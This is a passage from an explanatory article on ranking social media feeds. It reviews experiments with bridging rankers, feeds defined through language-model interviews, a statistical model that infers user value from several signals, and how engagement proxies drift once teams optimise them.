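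Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, although the paper's subtitle refers to reducing polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement". On X it rose by 0.32 minutes, which suggests that X's own ranking was not maximising use. However, the extension worked only on computers, so some of the time may have moved there from phones. Diverse Approval was the exception, significantly reducing active time on X.

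Users also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD on an index of four questions. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of the decline. Add News therefore advanced society's goal of less hostility but worked against the user's goal of a pleasant feed, perhaps because news is often grim or because it displaced posts from accounts people had chosen. The ranker that raised bridging posts and lowered toxic ones reduced polarisation by about as much without a significant decline in users' reported experience.

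#### Who stayed to the end

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Installed the extension | 17,095 |
| Kept it for at least a week | 9,386 |
| Answered the survey before the election | 5,700 |
| Answered the final survey in January | 3,739 |

The first large loss of participants cannot have biased the comparison, because everyone saw an unchanged feed for at least 14 days after signing up, but it limits the results to people willing to keep the extension. The later losses are more worrying because only 40% of the 9,386 participants answered the final survey, and by then the rankers had been changing feeds for months. People left at similar rates in every group, which rules out the simplest kind of bias. But people can leave two groups at the same rate for different reasons. If the most partisan users left the bridging group while bored users left the group with the ordinary feed, the bridging group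 would look less polarised even if no one's views had changed. Dropout is less likely to have biased the results for time on the platforms, because 5,294 people still had the extension in January.

The experiment's bridging score originally included a classifier for nuance, but the researchers removed it after finding that it mostly responded to comment length. If a platform had adopted that score and told its users, they would soon have written longer comments. The remaining classifiers also judge only text, so authors could learn to write posts that sound compassionate without being any fairer to their opponents. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarisation further as creators adapt, but that depends on whether creators find it easier to be constructive or just to sound constructive.

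### Feeds built from interviews

Asking users to describe the feed they want would avoid inferring it from clicks or single posts, but people are bad at describing it. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model interview users about what the feed was for, which topics belonged in it and what the posts should be like. One participant had asked for news about "my community" and, when asked where that was, specified north-east Ohio. Another language model then used the finished description to choose and rank posts from a pool of up to 20,000 Bluesky posts.

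All 400 participants in the main study first wrote a description without help. Half then had the interview, while the other half wrote a second description using a list of things to consider. Each person compared the two resulting feeds without being told which was which.

| Second description | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
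| Written with a list of points | 33% | 37% | 28% |

People also liked 56% of the posts in the interview feed, compared with 50% in their first feed. The list of points made no significant difference, so the questioning itself seems to have helped.

In an earlier version of the study, with 102 participants, the interview feed's ranking matched people's choices between pairs of posts 61% of the time, against 48% for the feed based on the unaided description, which is about the level of chance. But when people compared the feeds as a whole, 40% preferred the interview feed and 38% preferred the other. A feed can therefore rank individual posts better without people liking it more overall. One participant mainly wanted positive posts, but the interview produced a long description of fashion, and the preference for positive posts was lost. The researchers later had people rate the importance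 of each preference.

Interviews draw out wishes that a short description omits, so they address the risk that a proxy will leave out something people value. They don't settle how to weigh those wishes against one another. A strict description can also exclude nearly everything in the pool and leave the feed with irrelevant posts. Participants often copied suggestions from the interviewer, a language model, so the descriptions partly reflect its output. The study lasted a single session, which was too short to show whether participants would still want the same feed a month later, or whether people who write posts would start tailoring them to the model that reads them.

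### Inferring value from several signals

Another approach treats value as something nobody observes directly, as psychologists treat intelligence. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, used data from millions of Twitter users to build a statistical model that estimates the probability that a user values a tweet, given everything the user did with it. The model needs one action, called an anchor, whose meaning the designers assume. They chose the "See less often" button and assumed that people almost never value a tweet on which they press it.

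A simplified version shows how the anchor helps interpret other actions. Suppose users value half of all tweets, never press the button on those, and press it on 2% of the rest, regardless of their other actions on the tweet. They would then press it on 1% of all tweets. The rates in the second column are invented.

| What the user did | Share who also pressed "See less often" | Implied share not valued | Implied share valued |
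|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked | 0.9% | 45% | 55% |
| Replied | 0.8% | 40% | 60% |
| Retweeted | 0.2% | 10% | 90% |

Each figure in the third column is the rate in the second column divided by 2%. If users valued 80% of tweets instead of half, all the estimates would be higher but their order would stay the same. The full model also allows actions to depend on one another and, unlike a weighted sum, can learn that a combination of actions means something different from the sum of its parts.

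On the real data, the model also ranked retweets above replies and replies above clicks, whereas Twitter's 2023 formula gave a reply the weight of 13.5 retweets. The model's ranking fits the later finding by Epstein and colleagues that reposts matched users' values much better than replies did.

The accuracy of the estimates depends on the anchor. Some people who dislike a post would rather argue with its author than press a button, and if they rarely do both, the model will count their angry replies as a sign of value. To interpret the actions, Milli, Belli and Hardt also compared randomly chosen recommendations with algorithmic ones, assuming that the two sets differ only in how much value they contain. They warn that this can fail if the algorithm has been optimising clicks, because people may then click more for reasons unrelated to value. Those extra clicks would inflate the model's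 estimate of how valuable clicks are.

### Rechecking a measure after optimising it

Most of these measures are meant to give an early indication of a slower outcome, such as retention or lasting satisfaction. A company can test the link by checking whether past changes that raised the quick measure also raised the slow one, using changes it has tracked for a long time. It can then judge new changes within two weeks. The quick measure becomes less reliable when teams start designing changes to raise it.

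Suppose a company makes two kinds of change, each of which raises clicks by 1%. Better recommendations also raise retention by 0.10%, while extra notifications lower it by 0.05%. At first, nine in ten changes improve recommendations. Once teams earn rewards for clicks, they discover that notifications are easier to build.

| Better recommendations | Extra notifications | Rise in clicks per change | Average change in retention |
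|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1% | +0.085% |
| 50% | 50% | 1% | +0.025% |
| 20% | 80% | 1% | −0.020% |

The original finding that a 1% rise in clicks goes with a 0.085% rise in retention was correct for the mixture of changes the company was making at the time. That mixture has since shifted, but the company could not detect this by reanalysing those old experiments, and the two-week tests look equally good before and after the shift. To detect it, the company has to start a new holdout, keep it long enough to measure retention again, and repeat this as its teams find new ways to raise the measure.

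Industry experience cited by Stray and colleagues suggests that users take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm. YouTube's demotion of trashy videos took about as long to show a benefit. By that standard, the tests of "worth your time" and "Retentive Relevance", which lasted 15 and 14 days, were far too short to establish whether those measures belong permanently in a formula.

Companies usually choose retention as the slow measure because they can count it, but it tests only whether the quick measure still serves the company. Satisfaction is closer to the user's goal, but changes in it are much harder to detect. When Facebook compared its "meaningful social interactions" ranking with a holdout in 2018, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%, and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in wellbeing. A later internal document described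 such measures as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". They are better suited to an annual check on a very large holdout, using questions whose scores no team has been trying to improve.
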